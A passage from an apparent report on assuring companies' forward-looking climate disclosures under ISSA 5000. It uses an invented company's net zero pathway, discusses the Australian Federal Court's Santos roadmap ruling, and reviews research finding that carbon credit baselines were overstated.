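| Wrong or incomplete baseline | Check the base year, boundaries and basis of measurement; learn how ABC collected the data | Trace selected figures to their sources; consider the controls over the data |
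| Plans described as commitments | Check that the report separates completed actions from plans that need further decisions | Inspect approvals or contracts for selected actions |
| Management bias | Check that the report balances good news with obstacles | Look for optimistic assumptions and omitted constraints; try alternatives |
| Undisclosed uncertainty | Check that the uncertainty is prominent and that nothing implies guaranteed success | Check that the assumptions and methods reflect it, and that the disclosure suits such a long-term target |
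| Conflict with other information | Read the target against the rest of the annual and sustainability reports | Investigate and reconcile the differences |

Paragraph A457R suggests comparing the assumptions behind the target with those ABC uses elsewhere in its business. Suppose the pathway has a factory closing its gas boilers in 2027, but ABC's accounts spread their cost over a working life that ends in 2035. One of these assumptions is probably wrong. The assurer also needs to see management's reasons for rejecting alternative assumptions, for example if an engineer warned that a new grid connection would take five years and management assumed two.

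Errors of method can be harder to see because each step may look sensible. Suppose a factory's electricity causes 0.10 Mt of emissions. Its managers count a cut of 0.02 Mt from using less electricity and another 0.10 Mt from switching to renewable power. The cuts total 0.12 Mt, more than the electricity causes, because the managers have counted 0.02 Mt twice. Recalculating the pathway would reveal this error, but checking that ABC describes its method clearly might not.

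If a company promises to halve its emissions, overstating the baseline makes the promise easier to keep. ABC's target is zero whatever its baseline, but a wrong baseline would still distort its reported progress. Suppose ABC emitted 0.90 Mt in 2024 and its true figure for 2016 was 1.90 Mt, not 2.10 Mt. It would have cut its emissions by 53% while reporting a cut of 57%.

The weakness of limited assurance is clearest for the risk that ABC describes plans as commitments. The limited procedures consist mainly of reading the report to see whether it separates the two, but a report can do so and still misclassify a project. Inspecting the board's approval would show whether a project is a commitment, but the case lists that step only under reasonable assurance. ABC's management also presents the pathway as achievable, although parts of it depend on technological progress and on investment that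 nobody has approved yet. The assurer challenges management to explain this dependence in the report.

ABC's managers also have a motive to be optimistic. The IAASB's staff warn that pressure to meet publicly announced targets can make sustainability information more susceptible to fraud, especially as companies' controls over it are often less mature than those over their accounts. The board therefore required specific work on the risk that managers override the controls, but only for reasonable assurance. It reasoned that this work would need a deeper understanding of the controls than a limited assurance engagement involves.

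ABC should disclose uncertainty in proportion to the claim it makes. If it promises to "eliminate all emissions" on the first page of its report and mentions on page 90 that the plan needs new technology, most readers will see only the promise. The assurer could ask ABC to put the condition next to the target.

ABC's Scope 2 figures show why the assurer has to compare the target with other information. In 2024 ABC stopped using a type of renewable electricity certificate, which raised its reported emissions by 15%. If the pathway to 2030 still assumed that ABC would use those certificates, it would conflict with a decision ABC had already made and reported.

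At both levels, the assurer must also ask management to confirm in writing that it believes its significant assumptions are appropriate. ACCA and CA ANZ rank such statements near the weak end of their scale of evidence and direct observation near the strong end, but there is little to observe yet for a plan that runs to 2030. The assurer can, however, visit a factory that has already replaced its boilers and find out whether the project's cost and savings matched what ABC expected.

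### The assurer's own range

An assurer giving reasonable assurance can also develop its own estimate or range and compare management's figure with it. Paragraphs A460R to A462R suggest this approach when, for example, management's earlier estimates were poor, its controls are weak, or credible alternative assumptions exist. The assurer can put different assumptions into management's model, use another model, or hire a specialist. The range may include only amounts that the assurer has found reasonable and that sufficient evidence supports.

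In this invented example, ABC's remaining emissions are 0.90 Mt, and management expects to eliminate them with four actions: 0.20 Mt through renewable electricity, 0.30 Mt by replacing gas boilers, 0.25 Mt by electrifying vehicles and other equipment, and 0.15 Mt through efficiency. The assurer finds that the evidence also supports smaller savings. It also learns that the board has not approved the boiler project, so that project might save nothing by 2030.

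Most favourable case: 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90 Mt cut, leaving 0

Least favourable case: 0.15 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.45 Mt cut, leaving 0.45 Mt

Management's figure of zero is only just inside the assurer's range, because it requires all four actions to achieve the most that the evidence supports. Choosing the most favourable value for every action may be a sign of bias, which an assurer would miss by checking only whether zero was inside the range.

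The result also depends on whether the assurer finds good evidence that ABC can pay for the boiler project. If it doesn't, it has to leave out the project's emissions savings, and the range for remaining emissions becomes 0.30 to 0.45 Mt, which excludes zero. ABC could still truthfully state that it intends to reach zero, but it could not properly claim that the actions in its report are enough to get there.

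This test is less useful when the range is wide. If the evidence supported anything between 0 and 0.80 Mt, almost any pathway would pass. ISSA 5000 partly compensates by requiring an assurer who develops a range to also examine the company's disclosures about the uncertainty. An assurer with little basis for disputing the figure can therefore still find that ABC presented it as far more certain than it is.

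### When a forward-looking statement is misstated

Suppose ABC's report describes the boiler project, which would cut 0.30 Mt, as "committed", although the board has not voted on it. This is a misstatement about the present, because no commitment exists when ABC publishes the report. It is likely to be material, since the project accounts for a third of the remaining 0.90 Mt and readers could reasonably treat a committed cut as secure.

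The assurer judges the report by what ABC had decided and could have known at the time, not by whether ABC meets the target in 2030:

| What the report states | What has happened | Is it a misstatement? |
|---|---|---|
| ABC has committed to the project | The board has not voted | Yes |
| ABC plans the project, subject to board approval | The board has not voted | No |
| ABC plans the project, subject to board approval | The board rejected it a week before the assurer signed its report | Probably, unless ABC updates the text |
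| ABC has committed to the project | The board approved it, but the supplier went bankrupt in 2028 | No |

The third row reflects the assurer's duty to look for relevant events up to the date of its report. After that date it has no duty to keep looking, but it must respond appropriately if it learns of a fact that might have changed the report.

Paragraph A497 describes several other ways in which forward-looking information can be misstated. In ABC's case they might look like this:

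- **Unsuitable data.** ABC calculates its savings from the energy use of three modern factories and applies the result to thirty older ones.
- **Missing or inconsistent assumptions.** ABC assumes that its sales will grow by a third but leaves out the energy needed to make the extra products.
- **Assumptions that contradict management's decisions.** The pathway includes the closure of a factory that the board has decided to keep.
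- **Misapplied assumptions.** ABC enters a saving of 3% in its model as 30%.

Under paragraph A491(g), a misstatement is more likely to be material if it raises doubts about whether a plan is feasible, for example because the plan relies on unproven technology or on money that the company probably cannot raise. The assurer cannot predict whether a new kind of furnace will work by 2030, but if nobody has yet run one at the necessary scale, it can find that out and object if ABC's report describes the furnace as proven.

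ISSA 5000 distinguishes uncertainty about the future, which is not itself a misstatement, from uncertainty that a company creates by applying the criteria badly. Nobody knows exactly how clean the power grid will be in 2030, so ABC can only disclose that uncertainty. But if ABC does not know how much gas its factories burn because nobody collected the bills, it could remove the uncertainty by collecting them. In practice the two kinds may be hard to separate, and according to paragraph A496, a broad range of possible outcomes can make misstatements difficult to identify.

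A misstatement in a narrative is often easy to correct. ABC could replace "committed" with "planned, subject to board approval". If it refuses, the assurer has to understand why and then decide whether the misstatement is material, alone or together with others. Small exaggerations can become material together if they all make the company look better. If a material misstatement is not corrected, the assurer would normally qualify its conclusion or, if the effect is pervasive, give an adverse one.

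### One conclusion for the whole report

Unlike ISAE 3400, ISSA 5000 does not require separate conclusions on the assumptions and the preparation. If ABC's assurer gives reasonable assurance on the whole sustainability report, a single positive opinion covers last year's gas bills, the 2016 baseline and the assumptions about 2030. The evidence for the gas bills is much stronger, but the opinion does not show this.

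ISSA 5000 allows an assurer to give reasonable assurance on some parts of a report and limited assurance on others, as long as it clearly identifies which parts receive which level. ABC's assurer could give reasonable assurance on past emissions and limited assurance on the target and pathway. This would restore some of what the split report offers, although it would not separate the assumptions behind the pathway from the arithmetic. ABC would also have to agree to it for a good reason. Paragraph A223 gives a lack of evidence as an example of a bad reason for changing from reasonable to limited assurance after the work has been agreed.

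The main warning to readers appears in a separate section of the assurance report, headed "Inherent Limitations in Preparing the Sustainability Information". Paragraph 190(g) requires this section when there are significant limitations to describe, and the IAASB extended the draft requirement to cover forward-looking information explicitly. Respondents asked for sample reports containing such a section, but the board declined to include any in the standard because it feared that assurers would copy them. It did include some suggested sentences, such as a warning that actual results may fall outside a forecast range. A year later, the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) provided sample wording in some of its examples, limited to what the facts of each example could support.

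ABC's readers would learn far more from a statement that a third of the remaining cuts depends on a project its board has not approved than from a standard warning. The assurer can include this in its report, but ABC is primarily responsible for disclosing it because, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the sustainability information might not be presented appropriately without disclosures that help readers understand the uncertainty.

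### Whether a positive opinion misleads

A positive opinion on ABC's target is not a prediction that ABC will meet it. ACCA and CA ANZ list the belief that an assured target will be met as a common misconception, but they give no figures for how many readers hold it.

The two experiments in the previous section suggest that changing "in our opinion" to "nothing has come to our attention" would not reliably make readers more cautious about ABC's target. But neither experiment tested the case most relevant here, in which one positive opinion covers both past emissions and a plan for 2030.

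The positive opinion is defensible, because the assurer may have very good evidence on the questions it examined, such as whether the board adopted the target and whether the models use the stated assumptions. American assurers already give positive opinions on the assumptions behind profit forecasts. But a profit forecast usually looks only a year or two ahead, and a report on it contains little else. A climate target may look decades ahead and appear among hundreds of facts that the assurer could check against invoices. Mixing the target with those facts seems more likely to mislead readers than the positive wording, because they have no obvious reason to trust one part of the report less than another.

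Researchers could test this by showing people the same target with different assurance reports and asking how likely the company is to meet it. One group would see a single positive opinion, a second would see separate conclusions on past emissions and on the target, and a third would see those separate conclusions and also learn about the unapproved boiler project. If only the third group were more cautious, assurers should put less effort into the form of their conclusions and more into naming the conditions a target depends on.

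Companies may also advertise the assurance with a badge. ISSA 5000 does not let an assurer report its conclusion by a symbol alone, so a badge beside ABC's target would need a written report that readers can easily find, for instance through a link. Readers who don't open the report would see the target and the badge but not the limitations.

### Who answers for a missed target

Even a perfect examination of ABC's target in 2024 would not hold anyone accountable for it in 2030. This is a serious objection, because companies can gain from announcing a target long before they have to meet it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, Nature Climate Change) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and about 31% stopped reporting on them without disclosing the final outcome.

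They found that the failures had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings, although coverage and ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets. Investors may have expected some of the failures, so the lack of a share price reaction does not prove that nobody noticed them. But if companies get credit for announcing targets and aren't blamed when they miss them, they have a reason to promise too much.

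Assurance on later reports can answer part of this objection. By 2031 an assurer will be able to check ABC's emissions for 2030 like any other past figure. Readers may also see before 2030 that ABC is behind. On the straight line, its emissions should be down to 0.45 Mt in 2027, so a reported figure of 0.80 Mt for that year would show that it is behind.

An assurer can also object if ABC quietly drops the target. Under ISSA 5000, leaving out information that the criteria require can be a misstatement, and so can changing previously reported information without a reasonable justification or an explanation. The assurer can object only while ABC keeps publishing reports and having them assured. It cannot penalise ABC for missing the target, and a company that openly reports its failure may still receive a clean conclusion.

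The first examination makes later ones more effective because it records ABC's starting point. Suppose that in 2028 ABC raises its 2016 baseline from 2.10 to 2.40 Mt. Emissions of 0.60 Mt would then be a 75% cut instead of a 71% cut. ABC may have a good reason for the change, such as buying another company, but the assurer will have to evaluate whether it is appropriate.

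## Climate plans before assurers and a court in Australia

In Australia, assurers examine companies' climate plans under a mandatory reporting regime that began in 2025, and a court can examine them if someone sues the company for misleading investors. In February 2026 the Federal Court of Australia decided such a case about the net zero roadmap of Santos, a gas producer. According to *A lesson on climate disclosures*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, this was probably the first case anywhere to allege that a company's net zero target was misleading and not just inadequate.

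### When climate plans come under assurance

Each company in the regime publishes a yearly climate statement with a declaration by its directors. The most forward-looking parts are the climate targets, the transition plan and the scenario analysis, which examines how the business would fare under different climate futures. Scenario analysis is a projection in ISAE 3400's terms, because nobody has to expect the scenarios to happen.

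Assurers follow ASSA 5000, the Australian version of ISSA 5000, which AUASB (2025) brought into effect almost two years before the international start date. A separate standard, AUASB's *ASSA 5010* (2025), sets out how much of the report they must examine and at which level. Companies enter the regime in three groups:

| Year of reporting | What the assurer must do | Group 1: years starting | Group 2: years starting | Group 3: years starting |
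|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Limited assurance on governance, climate risks and opportunities, and Scope 1 and 2 emissions | January 2025 to June 2026 | July 2026 to June 2027 | July 2027 to June 2028 |
| Second | Limited assurance on the whole report | July 2026 to June 2027 | July 2027 to June 2028 | July 2028 to June 2029 |
| Third | Limited assurance on the whole report | July 2027 to June 2028 | July 2028 to June 2029 | July 2029 to June 2030 |
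| Fourth onwards | Reasonable assurance on the whole report | From July 2028 | From July 2029 | From July 2030 |

The first-year list leaves out targets, transition plans and scenario analysis. If a Group 1 company's financial year ends on 30 June, its transition plan needs no assurance in the report for the year to June 2026. The plan needs limited assurance in the next year's report and reasonable assurance in the report for the year to June 2029.

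Companies began publishing the first mandatory reports in early 2026. The assurer's conclusion attached to a report may not cover the net zero target. The AUASB allows assurers to examine more than the minimum, so readers have to check which disclosures the conclusion names. They also have to check in the second year, because last year's figures can appear beside this year's without any assurance if nobody had to examine them at the time.

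The first-year list does include any claim that a company faces no material climate risks or opportunities, so a company cannot avoid examination by making that claim.

The company directors' institute AICD (2025) pointed out that Australia is among the first countries to require reasonable assurance on reports of this kind. The EU has dropped its plan to do so. The requirement is an ambitious step for the AUASB, whose 2012 standard allowed only limited assurance on the assumptions behind a profit forecast. Assurers will need enough evidence to support a positive conclusion on plans that may run for decades.

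### Temporary limits on liability

The law also gives companies some relief while they learn to write these reports. Certain statements that would otherwise count as misleading may attract modified liability during the regime's first three years, according to *Santos clears the air*, a note from another law firm, Barry Nilsson. The note refers companies to Regulatory Guide 280, from the corporate regulator ASIC.

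The relief covers statements in a sustainability report, so it may not protect a chief executive who repeats the same promise at an investor event. Companies that enter the regime later get a shorter period of relief, because the three years run from the start of the regime. Barry Nilsson warns that shareholders may still bring class actions if they can link a disclosure failure to a change in the share price.

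For Group 1 companies, the relief overlaps with the period of weakest assurance. A transition plan in a company's first report needs no assurance, and parts of it may also carry less legal risk than usual, so investors have good reason to read it more sceptically than later plans.

### The reasonable-grounds rule

Australian law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in business. Nobody can show whether a prediction is true on the day a company publishes it, so courts look at the grounds for the prediction. If a person makes a statement about a future matter without reasonable grounds, the law treats it as misleading. Markovic (2026), the judge in *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited*, set out how the rule works.

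The test is objective. When the company made the statement, it must have had facts that would have given a reasonable person a basis for making it. An executive's sincere belief is not enough, and a prediction that comes true by luck may still have lacked reasonable grounds. Later events matter only if they help to show how likely the outcome was. A court, like an assurer, therefore does not treat a missed target as proof that the earlier statement was wrong.

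Readers of a forecast usually cannot see what its maker knew, so the law presumes that the maker had no reasonable grounds for it unless the maker produces evidence that it did. Once the company produces such evidence, the presumption no longer applies. Markovic held that Santos had done so, and she then rejected several claims because the other side had not established that Santos lacked reasonable grounds.

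A company can reduce what it has to justify by qualifying its statement. A company that says it will reach net zero if a market for hydrogen develops needs reasonable grounds only for that conditional statement. Leaving something out can also mislead, but usually only if readers could reasonably expect the company to disclose it.

Courts also consider how the company prepared the statement. If qualified people followed a careful process, a judge will need some reason to conclude that they all lacked reasonable grounds. But the quality of the process does not by itself determine whether the statement is sound.

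### Santos's roadmap

The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy organisation that owns Santos shares, sued Santos in 2021 over statements the company had made at an investor day on 1 December 2020 and in two reports published on 18 February 2021. Santos had described natural gas as "clean energy" and its planned hydrogen as "zero emissions". It had also announced targets to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and to reach net zero for those emissions by 2040. ACCR asked the court to declare that Santos had broken the law and to issue an injunction, but did not ask for damages.

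Santos emitted 5.0 Mt of carbon dioxide equivalent in its 2019–20 baseline year. Its roadmap showed emissions rising to 5.9 Mt in 2025 as production grew, and Santos assumed they would stay at that level until 2040 without further action. It then subtracted the reductions it expected from electrifying equipment, using and selling hydrogen, and storing carbon dioxide underground, known as carbon capture and storage (CCS). Hydrogen sales accounted for the largest reduction, 2.5 Mt a year after 2030, or 42% of the 5.9 Mt.

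### The flat baseline

ACCR challenged the assumption that emissions would stay at 5.9 Mt, because a higher baseline would have left Santos with more to cut. In May 2020, a board presentation had put 2030 emissions at 6.0 Mt, or up to 7.8 Mt if Santos pursued other growth opportunities. In August, the chief executive, Kevin Gallagher, told staff to hold emissions flat. He sent back a draft slide with an instruction about production: "Assume 120 mmboe [million barrels of oil equivalent] from 2025 onwards ie Flat!"

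The staff's forecasts did not support this combination. ACCR calculated from them that Santos would already emit 5.9 Mt in 2030 while producing only about 104 mmboe. Ying Luo, the engineer who prepared the slides, wrote to a colleague at the time that the flat emissions had "effectively no basis". In court she confirmed that the figures had come from the top without a "bottom up analysis", but said the decision made strategic sense to her.

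Markovic found the assumption reasonable. In her view, the staff's forecasts described options, and the chief executive was entitled to choose among them. Santos could hold emissions down by choosing fields whose gas contained less carbon dioxide. It estimated in its spreadsheets that existing projects emitted about 52,000 to 55,000 tonnes per million barrels of oil equivalent, and that possible new projects would emit 27,000 to 36,000.

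A rough calculation from these figures shows how much Santos would have had to change. Raising production from 104 to 120 mmboe requires another 16 mmboe:

16 × 27,000 = 432,000 tonnes

16 × 36,000 = 576,000 tonnes

Even if all the extra production came from the cleaner projects, emissions would rise by about 0.4 to 0.6 Mt, to between 6.3 and 6.5 Mt. To stay at 5.9 Mt, Santos would also have had to replace some of its existing production with cleaner gas or reduce emissions in another way. It may have been able to do this, and Markovic accepted that it intended to and could. But an assurer who found this difference would probably have asked to see which fields Santos meant to replace.

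Luo had suggested a simple remedy for a similar problem in the Cooper Basin, one of Santos's main gas regions. She proposed using Gallagher's figure on the slide with a note that no existing forecast supported it. An assurer could have asked for such a note in the published roadmap.

### The hydrogen assumptions

Santos planned to produce "blue" hydrogen, which is made from natural gas, with most of the resulting carbon dioxide captured and stored. Customers who burned this hydrogen instead of gas would cut their emissions. But the roadmap covered Santos's own emissions, so the company assumed it would receive about 2.5 million carbon credits a year, each representing one tonne of emissions its customers had avoided. When Santos published the roadmap, no method existed for it to earn credits by supplying blue hydrogen.

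ACCR used internal documents to trace how Santos had reached 2.5 Mt. Staff first considered replacing 10% of the gas in Australia's east coast market, by volume, which gave savings of roughly 1 Mt. After a meeting on 29 September 2020 they used 50%, which gave 4.4 Mt, and the board approved it in October. By the day before the investor day, the share was 30%. ACCR argued that nobody could explain exactly how the meeting had arrived at 50%, and that Santos had done no analysis to justify 30%.

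Santos also had no settled way to deliver the hydrogen. Two expert witnesses, one from each side, calculated that Santos would need to supply 340,000 tonnes a year to save 2.5 Mt. According to ACCR, the domestic transport options in Santos's documents added up to about 128,000 tonnes. The parties agreed that existing gas pipelines could carry a blend of at most 20% hydrogen by volume.

The roadmap also left out the emissions from making the hydrogen. A consultant's study for Santos estimated that a plant producing 800 tonnes a day would emit 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year even with CCS. A staff member had commented on a draft that the chart showed only the benefit of storing carbon dioxide.

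Markovic rejected each of these criticisms. She found that Santos had studied the market and had not "merely plucked figures out of the air". Santos could reasonably expect that someone would solve the transport problem and that the government would create suitable credits by 2040. The consultant's study was preliminary, and Santos had not yet chosen a plant. It intended to capture as much of the carbon dioxide as it could and offset the rest.

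Each of these expectations may be reasonable, but Santos needed the market, the transport and the credits to reach its figure. A roadmap can be more likely to fail than succeed even if each of its assumptions will probably hold. For example, if each of the three had a 70% chance of arriving by 2040, and the chances were independent, the chance of getting all three would be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The real chances are unknown and probably linked, since a government that wants a hydrogen industry might support all three.

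### What investors would have understood

The ruling depended heavily on how Markovic thought investors would read the roadmap. Santos argued that it had only announced a target and a present intention to pursue it. Markovic disagreed and held that the roadmap's statements were about the future. But she found that a reasonable investor would understand the roadmap as a prediction of what Santos could do "if markets, technologies and regulatory regimes emerge as anticipated". Such an investor would not assume that Santos had done a detailed economic analysis of a range of possible futures.

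She had some evidence for this reading. The chart used lighter colours for later years, and Gallagher had told investors that "the transportation challenges haven't been worked out yet". Professor Collis, an expert on corporate strategy, testified for Santos that no company can precisely plan specific initiatives many years ahead. Collis also said that a thorough strategy review usually takes at least four or five months and needs well-documented analysis. ACCR argued that Santos had taken only weeks, but Markovic regarded the roadmap as the result of work that began in 2016.

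In the terms of ISAE 3400, ACCR treated the roadmap as a forecast, while the judge treated it as closer to a projection, which needs much less support. The judge's reading is generous, given that Santos called the roadmap "clear and credible" and Gallagher described it as a "realistic, doable plan". An AI developer that publishes a safety roadmap could face the same dispute about how firm a commitment readers should take it to be.

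Her reading of "zero emissions hydrogen" is also open to question. She did not assume that investors had scientific training or knew the technologies well, yet she found that they would take the phrase to mean hydrogen made from gas with CCS and offsets. Santos's energy expert admitted that he had found no publication that used the phrase for blue hydrogen. However, one of ACCR's own experts had co-written an article reporting that Japan's hydrogen strategy used similar language.

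The court dismissed the whole case on 17 February 2026 and ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs. *ACCR appeals Federal Court's Santos decision* (Williamson, 2026) reported on 18 March that ACCR had appealed. ACCR argues that the judgment holds climate commitments to a much lower standard than investors expect, and leaves investors to investigate the assumptions behind each claim. A higher court may take a stricter view.

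### How the two examinations compare

| | Assurer | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Gets them from management, and must reflect any serious gap in its report or withdraw | Can order the parties to produce them |
| Questioning | Questions management and staff directly | Hears cross-examination of the witnesses that the parties call |
| Timing | Examines each year's report once the plan comes under assurance | Ruled more than five years after Santos's investor day |
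| Cost | The company pays | The parties pay, and the court ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs |
| Consequence | The company corrects the report or receives a modified conclusion | The court can declare a breach or order the company to stop |

The lawsuit gave the public a far better view of Santos's planning than an assurance report would have. An assurer might have seen the same emails, but readers would have learned only what it chose to report. ACCR also had a strong motive to look for faults, whereas a company pays its own assurer.

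Cross-examination was incomplete because Gallagher, who had set the baseline, did not give evidence. Markovic refused to infer that his evidence would have harmed Santos. An assurer could have questioned Gallagher directly and also asked management for the written confirmation that ISSA 5000 requires.

Cross-examination exposed weaknesses in the expert evidence. One of ACCR's witnesses, a chemical engineer, had publicly described hydrogen fuel as part of a "scam" by the fossil fuel industry. Markovic gave his evidence limited weight, although she noted that he was willing to concede gaps in his analysis. Assurers who rely on specialists also have to consider their objectivity, but they do so without cross-examination by an opposing lawyer.

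An assurer's greatest advantage over a court is that it can act earlier. The judgment came after more than half of the period to 2030 had passed, too late for anyone deciding whether to buy Santos shares in 2021. An assurer who objected to "zero emissions" in a draft could have had the wording changed before investors read it.

Few shareholders could afford to bring a case like this. The hearing took 15 days and involved at least nine experts. ACCR would have received no compensation if it had won, and it has to pay costs because it lost. Courts can therefore examine only a handful of plans, while mandatory assurance will cover every company in the regime.

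An assurer and a court can also reach different results on the same evidence. An assurer compares a plan with published criteria, which may require a company to disclose an important assumption even if investors don't expect it. Markovic had to decide what investors would have understood without that disclosure. If the criteria required Santos to disclose its reliance on 2.5 million credits a year, an assurer could have objected to the omission even though the lawsuit failed.

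Supporters of a company can exaggerate a court victory, just as they can exaggerate a clean assurance report. Australian Energy Producers, a gas industry body, wrote in *Court dismissal reinforces need for greater transparency around activist lawfare* that the court had recognised that Santos had a "clear and credible plan". But the legal test was only whether Santos had reasonable grounds for what it had told investors, and passing it does not mean that the plan is likely to work.

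### Whether the law should protect forecasts

The main argument for protecting forecasts from lawsuits is that companies will otherwise publish vague plans or none. Clear targets help investors compare companies and give staff something to work towards. Mandatory reporting strengthens the argument, because a company can no longer avoid the risk of being sued by staying silent. Santos won its case, but it spent four and a half years defending itself, and the public judgment quoted its private emails.

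Englart reports that an oil and gas association responded to the ruling by calling for "activist groups" to lose their right to sue. That would protect careless forecasts as well as honest ones, and the association's members would benefit directly.

ACCR told the court that liability would not discourage plans that companies had prepared diligently and announced honestly. Weak enforcement can hurt careful companies, because investors may be unable to tell a well-researched roadmap from one put together in a few weeks. The study of missed emissions targets in the previous section suggests that careful companies cannot rely on public opinion to punish bad forecasts either.

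The Santos ruling weakens the case for broad protection. Santos won even though its chief executive had overruled the staff's forecasts and its largest saving depended on credits it had no method to earn. A company with better records should have little trouble meeting the reasonable-grounds rule, although it may still have to pay to prove its case.

Temporary relief is easier to defend, because companies are still learning how to prepare these reports and assurers do not yet have to examine all of them. This reason weakens as assurance expands. By the time a transition plan receives reasonable assurance, the company should have collected much of the evidence it would need to defend the plan in court.

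## Carbon credit projections checked in advance and measured afterwards

It is too early to tell whether the climate plans that Australian assurers are starting to examine will work, but similar assurance of carbon credits can already be checked against results. For about two decades, assurers have reviewed projections behind carbon credits, including how much forest would disappear without a conservation project. Researchers have since compared many of these projections with what happened in similar forests that had no project. Most of the projections predicted far too much forest loss, so the projects received more credits than they should have.

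Companies buy carbon credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide, to offset their emissions. If a credit is not backed by a real reduction, a company that buys it can claim a cut that never happened.

### Validation and verification

ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for organisations that check claims in any field, defines validation as checking whether a claim about the future is plausible, and verification as checking whether a claim about the past is true. ISO 14064-3 makes the same distinction for claims about greenhouse gases.

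In 2022 an international forum of accreditation bodies asked whether a validation gives any assurance, since the ISO standards define assurance only for historical information. In ISO's *Proposed response to IAF request for clarification of intent* (2022), a small expert group proposed that a validator should give only limited assurance, and only on the "assumptions, limitations and methods" behind a forecast, not on the forecast itself.

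The model opinion in ISO 14064-3 copies the split report of ISAE 3400 almost word for word. This wording appears in the 2019 edition, and most of the forest projects that researchers have studied are older than that, but ISO says the first edition also drew on accounting standards. The record of carbon credits is therefore fairly direct evidence about the approach in ISAE 3400.

ISO 14064-3 seems to go further than ISAE 3400 in one respect. An annex describes validation as suitable when the validator can obtain sufficient evidence that the reductions "are likely to occur". A validator who took this seriously would have to form a view on the outcome as well as the assumptions.

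### How a forest project earns credits

Many credits come from REDD+, a scheme that pays projects for preventing deforestation. The early projects worked roughly as follows:

1. The developer chooses a forest to protect and a method from the list approved by a registry, the organisation that issues the credits. The largest registry is Verra, a private body in Washington.
2. The developer selects a reference area that is supposed to face similar threats. It measures past deforestation there and uses a model to predict how much of the project's forest would disappear without the project. This prediction is the baseline, and it usually stays fixed for ten years.
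3. A validator checks the baseline and the project's other assumptions against the method. One of these is additionality, the assumption that the project would not have gone ahead without money from credits.
4. The developer protects the forest and measures how much of it disappears anyway. A verifier checks the measurements.
5. The registry reviews the file and issues credits for the baseline loss minus the observed loss, converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide. It deducts some credits for leakage, which is deforestation that moves elsewhere, and for the risk that the forest later burns down.

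The developer chooses and pays the validator and the verifier, which people in this market usually call auditors. The registry also charges fees that depend on the number of credits.

Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 500 hectares a year, and the validator accepts this. In reality the forest would have lost 150 hectares. The project's rangers reduce the loss to 100 hectares, and each hectare lost releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Ignoring deductions, the yearly figures in this invented example are:

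Credits issued: (500 − 100) × 400 = 160,000

Real reduction: (150 − 100) × 400 = 20,000

Seven out of eight credits represent no real reduction in emissions, even though the verifier correctly confirmed that the forest lost 100 hectares. Without the rangers, the forest would have lost 150 hectares and the developer would still have received (500 − 150) × 400 = 140,000 credits because of the inflated baseline, seven times as many as the conservation work earned.

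Verification cannot correct an overstated baseline. A company's accounts eventually show whether its profit forecast was too optimistic, but a baseline describes what would happen without the project, and no later measurement of the project can show that. If a forest loses much less than predicted, the project looks successful whether rangers protected the forest or the prediction was too high.

### What researchers found afterwards

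Researchers estimate how much forest would have been lost without a project by studying similar forests that have no project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), which later appeared in Science, used a method called synthetic control. For each project, the researchers combined several unprotected areas, weighting them so that together they matched the project's deforestation before the project began. They then used deforestation in these areas after that date to estimate what the project's forest would have lost.

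West and colleagues began with 27 projects in six countries and dropped those for which they could not build a good comparison, which left 26 separate sites. Only six showed some evidence of reducing deforestation. The developers of the 18 projects with enough public information on their baselines had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that about 5.5 million of these, or 6%, would represent real reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

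Other kinds of project have the same problem as forest projects. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had issued almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimates that only about 16% of the credits from these projects represented real reductions. The share was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, an industrial waste gas, but 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves.

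For wind farms in China and forest management in the United States, the underlying studies found no statistically significant reductions, so Probst and colleagues counted these projects as having achieved none. That assumption is harsh, because a study can miss a small effect, but there are good reasons to doubt that the credits made much difference. Chinese wind farms that received money from credits looked no less profitable than those built without it, so investors would probably have built them anyway. American landowners tended to enrol forests they had already been logging less than average for decades.

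One study in the review was a randomised trial of an approved cookstove project in India. It gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. About 40% of the households with new stoves also kept using their old ones.

Later studies of forests find somewhat better results from the projects, but still find that too many credits were issued. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, applied synthetic control to 52 projects in 12 countries. According to Eos' *REDD Results and Realities*, forest preservation supported only 13.2% of the credits. Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* reports that about a fifth of the projects achieved the reductions they had claimed.

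*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. It estimated that 36 had reduced deforestation, although the evidence was statistically significant for only 12. Together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects account for much of this excess. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio falls to about 4.

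Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they achieved. Julia Jones, who worked on the study, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". The rangers in the invented example did save 50 hectares a year.

Buyers noticed the failures, unlike the investors who barely reacted when companies missed their emissions targets. Swinfield and colleagues report that the controversy helped reduce the value of the voluntary carbon market by more than $1.1 billion in 2023.

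### Objections to the comparisons

The independent estimates are also uncertain, because neither researchers nor developers can observe what would have happened without a project. Verra rejects the work of West and colleagues. In *Beyond the Headlines*, its reply to later critics of carbon auditing, Verra says its own technical review found serious flaws in that work's methods and assumptions.

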